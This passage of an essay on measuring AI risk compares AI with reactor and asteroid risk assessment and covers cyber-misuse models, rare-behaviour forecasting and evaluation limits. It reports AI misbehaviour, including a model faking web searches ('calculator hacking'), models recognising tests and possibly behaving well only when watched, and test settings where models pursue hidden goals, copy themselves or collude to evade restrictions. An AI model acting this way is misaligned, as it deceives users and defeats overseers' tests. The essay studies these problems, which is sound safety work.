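Nuclear engineers once depended on judgement too. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission estimated that a severe accident at a large reactor might kill 3,400 people. It had only experts' guesses for the probability, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion a year for each reactor. Regulators concentrated on showing that a plant could survive specified accidents, such as a sudden break in its largest pipe.

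The 1975 Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) replaced the guesses with a calculation. Jackson and colleagues describe it as the first large-scale use of two techniques for estimating the chance of catastrophic failure in a complex machine. An event tree starts with a mishap, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. A fault tree starts with a failure, such as the loss of emergency cooling, and traces it back to the broken pumps, stuck valves and human errors that could cause it. The team, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, had industrial records of how often many of these parts failed. It estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation.

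The study's summary compared 100 reactors with meteorites and gave both about a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing 1,000 people or more. Critics said these figures were falsely precise. A review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis reported in 1978 that the method was sound but the team had greatly understated its margins of error. The panel could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

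One of the hardest problems was accounting for a single event that disables several safeguards at once. In March 1975, before the final version of the study appeared, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation. The fire damaged cables serving many safety systems. Multiplying the failure rates of those systems as if they were independent would have made such a loss seem almost impossible.

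The accident at Three Mile Island followed in March 1979. By then, American commercial reactors had operated for roughly 400 years in total, so an estimate of one meltdown per 20,000 years of operation implied only a 2% chance of one so soon. That suggests the estimated risk was too low, though one accident can't prove it. WASH-1400 was better at ranking the dangers. It had found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the giant pipe breaks that worried regulators, and at Three Mile Island a valve stuck open and operators cut back the emergency cooling. From 1988 the commission asked every plant to look for its own weak points, and most used WASH-1400's techniques.

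Like nuclear engineers, AI analysts could benefit from a causal model before its overall risk estimate is reliable. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models may give very different figures for annual damage and still show that the same safeguard would help most. But nuclear engineers began with records of how their components fail, and AI analysts lack such records. Traditional risk assessment also assumes that engineers can list most of the possible failures in advance. Jackson and colleagues think this assumption is poorly suited to AI that works in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide its errors.

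### Nine models of cyberattack

The most detailed attempt to bring these methods to AI comes from SaferAI, a non-profit organisation. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine kinds of cyberattack. For each kind they calculate

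expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

If 100 gangs each make 50 attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success causes $300,000 of damage, the total damage is $30 million a year. If AI raises all four factors by half, the damage rises about fivefold, to $152 million. Moderate errors in estimating the four factors can multiply in the same way.

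The team chose its nine scenarios from about 560 combinations of attacker, target and method. They range from an amateur who sends phishing emails to a state that steals secrets. For each scenario, the team first estimated the damage without useful AI, using case histories and figures published by police forces, government agencies and security companies. An outside expert then reviewed each model. To test this review, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one model and gave it to an expert, who objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but the test covered only one expert and one model.

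To estimate an attack's chance of success, the team divides the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or moving between its computers. If an attack needs every step to succeed, the team multiplies the steps' probabilities. If an attacker can try two independent routes, with chances p and q of working, the probability that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q).

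The team then had to estimate how much AI changes each factor. It used two benchmarks, Cybench, which is a set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. It asked experts to imagine an AI that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty, and to estimate what a criminal group could do with it. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, which required about 50 estimates from each expert. The experts gave a best guess and a plausible range, discussed their reasons in a workshop run by superforecasters, and then answered again.

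For the other eight scenarios, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced the estimates by playing five different cybersecurity experts. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values. A computer then picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplied the values. Repeating this process many times produced a distribution of possible damages.

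The AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest rise in phishing. An AI able to solve all the benchmark tasks raised it further. Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute part of the fall to the language model that simulated the experts. The baseline ranges had a long tail of very high values, which pulled up the average. The language model often replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ranges, which lowered the average even where the reasons it gave suggested little change.

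Human experts and the language model both gave estimates for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When the team combined the factors, the increase in risk could be more than ten times as large with the human estimates as with the model's. The totals for the other eight scenarios might therefore be very different if human experts had supplied the estimates. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, which they offer so that critics can identify the inputs they dispute.

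The models also leave things out. Murray and colleagues assume that criminals can get around an AI system's safeguards and that defenders don't improve in response, which would make their estimate of the damage too high. They say their method probably underestimates very rare, very large losses. Jackson and colleagues add that most current models treat their inputs as independent, though an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Ten inputs form 45 pairs that might be correlated, and nobody has the data to estimate all of those correlations.

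At least one of SaferAI's results can be tested. Murray and colleagues predict that criminals will carry out noticeably more attacks combining data theft with encryption once AI can solve all of BountyBench. Security companies count such attacks, so they could notice if the increase did not appear. Proving that AI had caused an increase would be harder, because both attackers and AI systems change from month to month.

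*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approach to estimate that a leading AI model would add about $68 billion a year in cybercrime losses if anyone could use it. That estimate is proportional to existing cybercrime losses, which the paper puts at $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Across that range, the estimate of added losses runs from about $14 billion to $136 billion. Most of the other inputs are the team's own assumptions.

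Anterola and colleagues conclude, more modestly, that the added damage would exceed $1 billion a year. This holds across the whole range for existing losses, and also if better defences cancel out all the extra phishing and other low-skill crime, which leaves about $18 billion. A rough model can be good enough to show whether a risk exceeds a threshold, but only if its untested assumptions aren't badly wrong.

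For biological weapons, the same team judged the evidence too limited to support a numerical estimate. Language models mainly help with information, but several stages of such an attack depend on physical materials or practical skill, and few tests cover the later stages. The team also warns against simply multiplying probabilities along one sequence of stages when attackers have alternatives. If a stage has three independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 27%, so an analyst who modelled only one route would understate the risk.

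### Why loss of control is harder to model

The two SaferAI studies estimate how much AI adds to an existing kind of crime. This method works badly for an event that has never happened. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers attacking a uranium-processing plant. If the current number of attacks is zero, multiplying it by any factor still gives zero, so the analyst has to choose a starting number without historical data. Loss of control presents the same problem on a larger scale.

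These are the main sources of the inputs for four hazards:

| Hazard | How often it begins | Chance that it runs its course | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | Telescope counts, craters | Orbits and physics | Simulation, checked against smaller explosions |
| Reactor accident | Operating records | Fault trees, with some judgement about human error | Simulation |
| AI-assisted ransomware | Crime data, adjusted by experts | Past attacks, adjusted by experts | Past losses, adjusted by experts |
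| Loss of control | Judgement | Judgement | Set by the definition of the event |

Murray and colleagues believe their method could be extended to loss of control, because it too involves an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. Researchers can test some of the early steps experimentally, such as whether a model can copy itself to another computer or hide what it's doing from a monitor. But Jackson and colleagues note that loss of control has no accepted catalogue of steps like MITRE ATT&CK, and no historical cases to show whether a list of scenarios is nearly complete. If analysts model only some of the routes to a disaster, their estimate of the total risk will tend to be too low.

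Researchers have begun to use simulated failures in place of real ones. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) describes a score meant to predict which AI systems are at risk of escaping control. It tests the score in closed environments where, for example, a model might pursue a hidden goal while giving obedient answers, or several models might cooperate to get around a restriction. If high-scoring models fail more often, the score has some predictive value. The experiment can't show how often such a failure would lead to deaths outside the closed environment, which is the most important step in the causal chain to quantify.

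Wisakanto and colleagues recommend broad bands for risks like these, each covering roughly a factor of ten. Bands avoid the false precision of a figure such as 5.1%, but the uncertainty still grows when probabilities are multiplied. If three steps each have a probability between 1% and 10%, their product lies between one in a million and one in a thousand. Assessors can make the result easier to challenge by documenting their reasons for each band, but the final band may still be too wide to show whether a safeguard is worth its cost.

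### Is capability a measure of size?

Impact energy gives astronomers a common scale for asteroids of every size. The nearest equivalent for AI is a measure of capability. METR's time horizon is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a human expert would take. METR found that the horizon for 50% success doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. People can use either measure to compare systems and follow a trend, which they can't do with a P(doom).

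An asteroid's mass and speed determine its energy, but an AI system's performance depends on how people use it. Anterola and colleagues discuss a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Increasing the AI's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text it reads and writes, improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Systems with similar average scores can also differ in ability. GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview both completed 22 steps on average, but GPT-5.5 finished the attack in two out of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six.

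The larger gap in a causal model of AI is between capability and harm. Doubling an asteroid's width multiplies its energy by about eight, and researchers can estimate from that energy how large an area the blast would flatten. Nobody has a comparable damage curve for AI. If the time horizon doubles from four hours to eight, expected deaths might double or rise a thousandfold. They might also fall, because defenders can use the same skills to find and repair weaknesses. Touzet and colleagues therefore treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model and object when companies present them as measures of risk.

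SaferAI's expert survey is an early attempt to draw such a curve, linking harder benchmark tasks to larger losses. However, the links are judgements, and the benchmarks soon become too easy. In December 2025, Murray and colleagues could still use Cybench to describe AI more capable than any that existed. By July 2026, leading systems solved about 93% of it, and Anterola and colleagues excluded it because it no longer distinguished the best systems from the others. Researchers can replace a benchmark, but they then have to survey the experts again.

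### When the model itself is wrong

Even a careful calculation can rest on a mistake. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release about 6 megatons. It released 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing to the explosion. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The physicists made this mistake even though the explosion followed known physics and they had tested other bombs before.

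Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include this kind of error in a risk estimate. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument about its probability is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Most risk assessments report only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is correct. For very small risks, the second half of the formula can be far larger. Suppose a future risk model puts the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at one in a million, and its authors are 90% sure that it's sound. If it isn't, they fall back on the 3% median that AI experts gave in the 2022 forecasting tournament:

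P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.9 + 0.03 × 0.1 ≈ 0.003

The risk is about 0.3%, or 3,000 times the model's figure. Lowering the model's figure to one in a billion would make almost no difference, while halving the probability that the model is wrong would halve the risk. Nearly all of the result depends on whose judgement is used as the fallback. Using the superforecasters' 0.38% instead would give about 0.04%.

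Nuclear engineers and statisticians can build some of this doubt into a risk model by adding a "leak", the probability that the event happens in a way the model leaves out. Murray and colleagues recognise that their models need a leak, but set it to zero to keep this first version simple. For a common crime such as ransomware, an analyst could estimate the leak from attacks that fit none of the model's scenarios. For loss of control, the analyst would have to guess the leak, which might be the largest number in the model.

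Doubt about the model matters much less for an asteroid estimate. If astronomers put the yearly chance of extinction by asteroid at one in 100 million, and there is a 1% chance that their argument is unsound, they can still use the limit of 1 in 87,000 a year that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues drew from the long survival of *Homo sapiens*. Using that limit in the second half of the formula gives a total of about one in 8 million. This is twelve times the original estimate but still very small, and calculating it doesn't require anyone's P(doom).

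## Can anyone measure what share of dangerous AI behaviour has been found?

By 2025 astronomers had found about 44% of the near-Earth objects wider than 140 m. An AI company that has tested a model for months can list the dangerous behaviour it found, but it can't say what percentage of the whole that list represents. To work that out, it would need:

- things it can count, with a rule for deciding when two reports describe the same thing;
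- an estimate of how many there are in total;
- a known chance that its search detects each kind;
- a population that stays much the same between the search and the time when someone relies on the result.

Asteroids meet these conditions fairly well. AI behaviour meets none of them fully, though researchers have found partial substitutes.

### Estimating a total from two searches

Suppose two teams independently test the same AI model. One finds 60 types of failure, the other finds 50, and 30 types are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's 60, so it probably finds about half of all the failures there are. Its own 50 would then be half of the total:

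total = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100

Together the teams found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 types, so the search looks 80% complete. Even if the method's assumptions hold, the estimated total of 100 types could be off by about 15 in either direction by chance.

Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. In *The Undiscovered*, Geer (2015) suggested using it to estimate how many security flaws in a program remain undiscovered, by hiring three or more independent firms to attack the program. He knew of nobody who had tried this, but software engineers had studied the method for other faults since at least 1993, when Vander Wiel and Votta examined whether parallel reviews of a software design could reveal how many faults the reviewers had missed. They simulated the reviews because they couldn't control how hard real faults were to find.

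As with dark asteroids, the estimate will be too low if some failures are harder to find than others. Suppose the model has 1,000 types of failure, but 900 are so obscure that neither team can trigger them. The teams would still find 60 and 50, with 30 in common, and calculate a total of 100. They would think they had found 80% of the failures when they had found only 8%. Specialisation makes the estimate too high. If one team looks mainly for deception and the other for hacking, they might have only 10 finds in common, and the formula would give a total of 300.

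Real searches have both problems. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 31,000 reports of security flaws in the web browser Firefox and in Chromium, the code behind Google Chrome. Depending on the browser and the type of release, a second person independently reported between 4% and 12% of the flaws. The overlap may be low because outside researchers, the companies' own staff and attackers tended to find different kinds of flaw, and because developers fixed some flaws before anyone else could find them. It does not necessarily mean that a huge number of flaws remain undiscovered.

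Instead of simulating surveys as astronomers do, an AI company could plant known faults in a model and count how many its auditors find. This would show how well the auditors detect faults like the planted ones, but not how well they detect a kind of failure nobody has thought of.

### What counts as one failure?

Astronomers can use orbits to tell whether two telescopes have seen the same asteroid, but AI failures have no such identifier. If an agent lies about having searched the web in one session and about having run a test in another, an auditor could count these as one type of failure or two.

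That choice can greatly change the result. Suppose the two teams sort the same evidence into finer categories and report 120 and 100 types, with 20 in common. The estimated total becomes 600, so the combined list of 200 is about 33% complete, though neither team has observed anything new.

In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) ask how likely the next session is to produce a type of failure that testers haven't seen before, which avoids estimating the total number of types. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a simple way to estimate this kind of chance. If testers run 1,000 sessions and 40 types of failure turn up exactly once, the chance that the next session will show a new type is about 40/1,000, or 4%. This chance is closer to a measure of residual risk than of completeness, because a common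 undiscovered failure adds more to it than a rare one.

A developer who keeps recalculating this figure and stops testing as soon as it looks low may stop during a lucky run. Li and colleagues therefore calculate an upper limit that remains valid however often the developer checks it. They tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, after using a language model to help sort the failures into 538 types. On average, it took about 3,000 sessions to establish with 95% confidence that the chance of a new type was below 10%. A 10% limit may help a company decide when to release a coding tool, but it is far too loose for failures that could kill people.

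The limit also depends on how failures are sorted into categories. A developer who used a few broad categories would reach the target sooner without making the agent any safer. In an artificial case where Li and colleagues counted every failure as a new type, the chance of a new type never fell. Their method gives a minor error the same weight as a disaster. They point out that no amount of sampling can put an upper limit on the expected harm if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

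Even a complete list of one model's dangerous behaviours might be out of date for the next model. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 introduced a form of misbehaviour that a complete list of its predecessor's failures would not have included. The model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. Astronomers can keep adding to the same catalogue because the asteroid population changes very little from year to year.

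### A hundred thousand software flaws

Software flaws look like a more promising case, because security organisations have a shared system for numbering them. These organisations recorded more than 100,000 new flaws between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to figures from the security company VulnCheck in Loupia's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). VulnCheck says researchers found most of the new flaws with the help of AI. The count exceeded a forecast in Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*.

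A rising count of known flaws doesn't show how many remain. Researchers have found half of them if there were 200,000 at the start of the year, but only 1% if there were ten million. The difference matters because, as Geer explains, fixing one flaw out of six is a real improvement, while fixing one out of 6,000 has no detectable effect.

Firefox shows how much the number of flaws found depends on the searcher. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that the browser's developers fixed 22 flaws after a search with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They then searched with an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and fixed 271 more. If they had concluded after the first search that few flaws were left, they would have been badly wrong.

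Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, nevertheless calls the defects "finite" and thinks defenders can now find them all, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. In *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, Spring (2023) argues from the theory of computing that their number may be practically unlimited. The evidence from past searches is mixed. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) describes a study of the OpenBSD operating system in which reports of old flaws declined over 7.5 years, though the median flaw had survived for at least 2.6 years. In a study of two web servers, researchers kept finding flaws at a roughly steady rate, as they would if the total were very large. Holley could be right about a fixed piece of code and Spring about software in general, because programmers keep writing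 more of it.

Knowing the total would still not be enough to estimate the danger. The Next Web reports that VulnCheck identified 1,061 flaws found with AI assistance, of which attackers had exploited only 14 (1.3%). An analyst would have to weight each flaw by the harm it might cause, as nuclear regulators do with near misses.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to appear in tests

Developers may test a model on a few thousand queries before millions of people start using it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) shows how a small test can help predict what will happen in a much larger deployment. A language model can answer the same query in different ways, so each query has some probability of producing a particular harmful answer. Because the model calculates a probability for every word it might write next, researchers can compute the chance of a specific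 harmful answer even if it never appears in the test.

Jones and colleagues found that the probability for the riskiest query rises in a regular way as the number of queries grows. If p is that probability and n is the number of queries, then approximately

−log p = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that they estimate from the ten riskiest queries in the test. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 1-in-100-million chance of producing the harmful sentence, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1-in-a-million chance. In powers of ten, −log p has fallen from 8 to 6, a drop of a quarter. The forecast is that it will fall by another quarter with each tenfold increase:

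| Number of queries | Chance for the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 2,400 |

Jones and colleagues checked the method by generating 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples and compared them with the results for larger ones. When they used 900 queries to predict the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all their sample sizes and models, the share was 72%, and the forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average. They also forecast fairly accurately whether a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, though such answers may not match what a model does when it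 can act freely.

The method assumes that the test queries resemble the ones people will later send, which isn't true when an attacker keeps changing approach until something works. The researchers also have to name the behaviour in advance, so they can estimate how often a known type of failure will occur but not how many unknown types there are. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of queries, but they tested it only across a thousandfold increase or less. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase, and titotal's terrorism example showed that a small bend in the curve can cause a large error when extrapolating that far.

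*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often a model gives rare harmful answers, using a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as repeatedly querying the model would take. The researchers alter the model's internal signals to make an unsafe version, collect harmful answers from it, and calculate how much less likely the original model is to give each one. If the unsafe version gives harmful answers 20% of the time, and the original is 2,000 times less likely to give each of those answers, the original's rate is 1 in 10,000. But the method requires access to the model's internal workings, and small changes in the wording of a query could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

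These methods are still unsettled. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports estimates for 12 models, but only for behaviour that wastes computing resources, which is much easier to measure than an attempt to escape control. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for generating realistic examples of rare behaviour. None was both efficient and faithful to what the model would do, even when a simple text pattern could define the behaviour.

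OpenAI has gone further and checked forecasts against real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had a new model write the next reply in conversations that users had held with an older model. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in those replies, then counted the same kinds in real conversations after release. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of what they found after release. In a retrospective test, the method would also have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out.

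For GPT-5.4, however, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. Overall, their forecasts for that model were no better than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as before, but were better where the rate had changed substantially. OpenAI can check its forecasts soon after each release, which is not possible with a P(doom), but they concern events much more common than a catastrophe. Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of a million conversations will probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. If people held a billion conversations with the model, that failure would occur about 100 times.

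### Why a clean test proves little

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test without any failures should reassure people. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to either 0.1% or 0.05% of queries, and a tester wants to know which. With 520 queries, the size of one well-known public test, the chance of seeing no harmful answers is 59% at the higher rate and 77% at the lower. A test with no harmful answers therefore cuts the odds of the higher rate by less than a quarter. If the two possible rates were 1% and 0.5%, the same result would cut those odds about fourteenfold.

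Searching more skilfully helps more than adding queries. Kaur gives the example of an attack that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If the attack fails once, the odds that the model is dangerous fall ninefold. An ordinary test would need about 4,400 queries to provide as much evidence about a 0.1% failure rate. The attack's percentages are invented, though, and measuring real ones would require a collection of models already known to be dangerous or safe.

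A model may also fail a task because testers gave it too little time, poor tools or an unhelpful prompt. Failure is therefore weaker evidence about a model's abilities than success, which proves that the model can do the task. Testers can also miss harmful answers if they sample too few. Angell and colleagues gave 313 dangerous requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model trained to refuse them. It complied with 1.6% of the requests when they sampled one answer to each, but complied at least once with 74% when they sampled 10,000 answers to each.

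Some models can also recognise a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts of its own work into tests and real use. It identified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every kind of traditional test, and mistook about 5% of real conversations for tests. In tests of whether it would misbehave, its written reasoning included a mention of being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% in real use. The simulated conversations were much closer to real ones in this respect, which is a good reason to use them. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that the output of Claude Mythos 5.2 also included suspicions that researchers were testing it.

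A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently in real use. But if a model did behave well whenever it recognised a test, its thousandth clean result would add almost nothing to its first, because both would reflect the same strategy. Kaur's calculations would then greatly overstate how much the thousand tests proved, because they treat the results as roughly independent.

### Counting chips and data centres

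Hardware is much easier to count than behaviour. The research group Epoch AI searches news reports, building permits and satellite images for AI data centres. It looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations in the satellite images. It estimates each site's computing capacity from its power supply and the chips its owner is likely to have. Because few companies make advanced AI chips, Epoch AI can also use their sales to estimate the world's total AI computing capacity.

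Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the catalogue covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The world total is therefore probably between 1.3 and 3.3 times what the catalogue contains. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gave a figure of 44% in September, when the catalogue covered 86 sites. It now covers 96. An older database of computing clusters, from *GPU Clusters* by Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, covered an estimated 10% to 20% of the world total in March 2025.

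This measures completeness against an independent estimate of the total. But the missing half probably differs from the half in the catalogue, because Epoch AI concentrates on large sites and covers the United States better than other countries. It expects to miss many data centres below 100 megawatts and has trouble assessing buildings whose cooling equipment is not visible from above.

High coverage would help a government work out who could train the largest models and where to send inspectors. It would also reduce the chance that someone had built an enormous data centre in secret. But a building's owner is not always its user, and Epoch AI says the arrangements between AI companies and the firms that rent them computers are often secret. Epoch AI also thinks most AI computing probably doesn't go to the leading AI companies.

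Large training runs are harder to count than the data centres where they take place. Epoch AI keeps a list of AI models with estimates of the computing used to train them, but a company can start a run without announcing it. Satellite images don't show whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

A catalogue that covered every data centre would still not show which models were dangerous. Two developers could use the same number of chips to train models with very different safeguards. Running a model also takes far less computing than training it, so someone who stole a dangerous model could use it at a small site, the kind a catalogue is most likely to miss.

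## What changes when the hazard responds to the people studying it?

An AI developer that wants to avoid inspection can rent many small data centres instead of building a large one. Asteroids can't react to a survey, so each new observation of 2024 YR4 brought astronomers closer to a fixed answer. Developers, governments and criminals may all behave differently once someone publishes an estimate of AI risk, and the risk changes with their behaviour.

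In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster". He argues that the risk depends on how carefully companies train and test their models and on what governments require of those companies. This view suits a company that sells AI, but its premise is hard to dispute. A probability of catastrophe is therefore ambiguous unless its author says which policies it assumes.

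### Three answers to one question

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe agree on everything that matters about the risk of an AI catastrophe before 2050. They put the risk at 20% if governments add no new rules and 5% if governments adopt strict licensing, and they put the chance of licensing at 40%.

A journalist asks each of them how likely a catastrophe is. Ana says 20%, because she means the risk if nothing changes. Ben is campaigning for licensing, so he gives the risk under that policy, 5%. Chloe gives an all-in estimate, which weights each case by how likely it is:

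0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 5% = 14%

The highest answer is four times the lowest, though the three people do not disagree. If an election then raises the chance of licensing to 80%, Chloe's estimate falls to 8% even though no one has learned anything new about AI.

A legislator voting on licensing needs both Ana's and Ben's numbers, because the 15-point difference between them is the benefit of the law. Chloe's figure is more useful to someone who can't influence the policy, such as a pension fund manager. Marcus Williams's 70% is the same kind of number as Ana's, because it assumes a world without regulation or a slowdown. The AI Impacts survey did not specify a policy, so its respondents could have answered as Ana, Ben or Chloe did.

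Even a forecast that names a policy can mislead, because governments are more likely to regulate AI if it looks dangerous. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and new rules would halve the risk in both cases:

| | Risk without rules | Risk with rules | Chance that governments adopt rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is hard to control | 40% | 20% | 90% |
| AI is easy to control | 2% | 1% | 10% |

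The rules halve the risk, but someone who compared forecasts for futures with and without them would conclude that they triple it. AI is hard to control in most of the futures with rules, so the average risk is about 18% in those futures and about 6% in the others. To find the rules' real effect, a forecaster has to imagine governments deciding by coin toss whether to adopt them, regardless of how hard AI is to control. The risk is then 21% without rules and 10.5% with them.

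### Warnings that change the outcome

In the late 1990s, engineers warned that computers storing years as two digits might fail on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. People still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster, partly because some countries that did much less, such as Italy, also had few failures.

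The AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, could end up in a similar argument. In 2025 it published a scenario in which advanced AI leads to disaster. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group now wants to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. If governments follow this advice and no disaster happens, critics could say that the 2025 scenario was wrong, and nobody will be able to check what would have happened without the delay. A scoring rule that ignored the delay's possible effect would penalise forecasters for persuading governments to act.

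Warnings can also make people hurry. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter telling President Roosevelt that Germany might develop an atomic bomb. The letter helped start the American programme, which produced a bomb in 1945, while German scientists never came close to building one.

Similar pressures affect AI. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. A forecast that such AI is close may therefore persuade one reader to slow down and another to speed up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues reply in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to copy or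 steal. The size of that effect depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American models, which outsiders can only estimate.

Criminals respond to safeguards as well. Even if a company's filter blocks 99% of harmful requests, someone who tries 300 independent wordings has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. Criminals may also switch to another company's model, in which case the first company will see fewer incidents but total crime may hardly fall.

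AI developers could adapt in much the same way to a limit on their own models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. More capable models usually have lower perplexity. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports the idea but warns that developers could game it. It points out that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so it could stay within the limit. An asteroid's brightness is also an imperfect guide to its size, but nobody has a reason to manipulate it.

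### Measuring systems that keep improving

Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees to assess whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

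Even for this one company, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). According to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), METR says the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

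The estimate also depends on which models an analyst can see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that adding Anthropic's newer internal models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that data from public models alone could suggest no general acceleration. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

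Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If so, publishing the best measurements of how fast the hazard is growing could make it grow faster. Publication might not settle the question, since METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Astronomers can observe an asteroid without anyone's permission and publish its orbit for anyone to check.

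Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling may matter more than it seems to. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her argument has four steps:

1. A model's capability depends on both the computing power used in training and the quality of the methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
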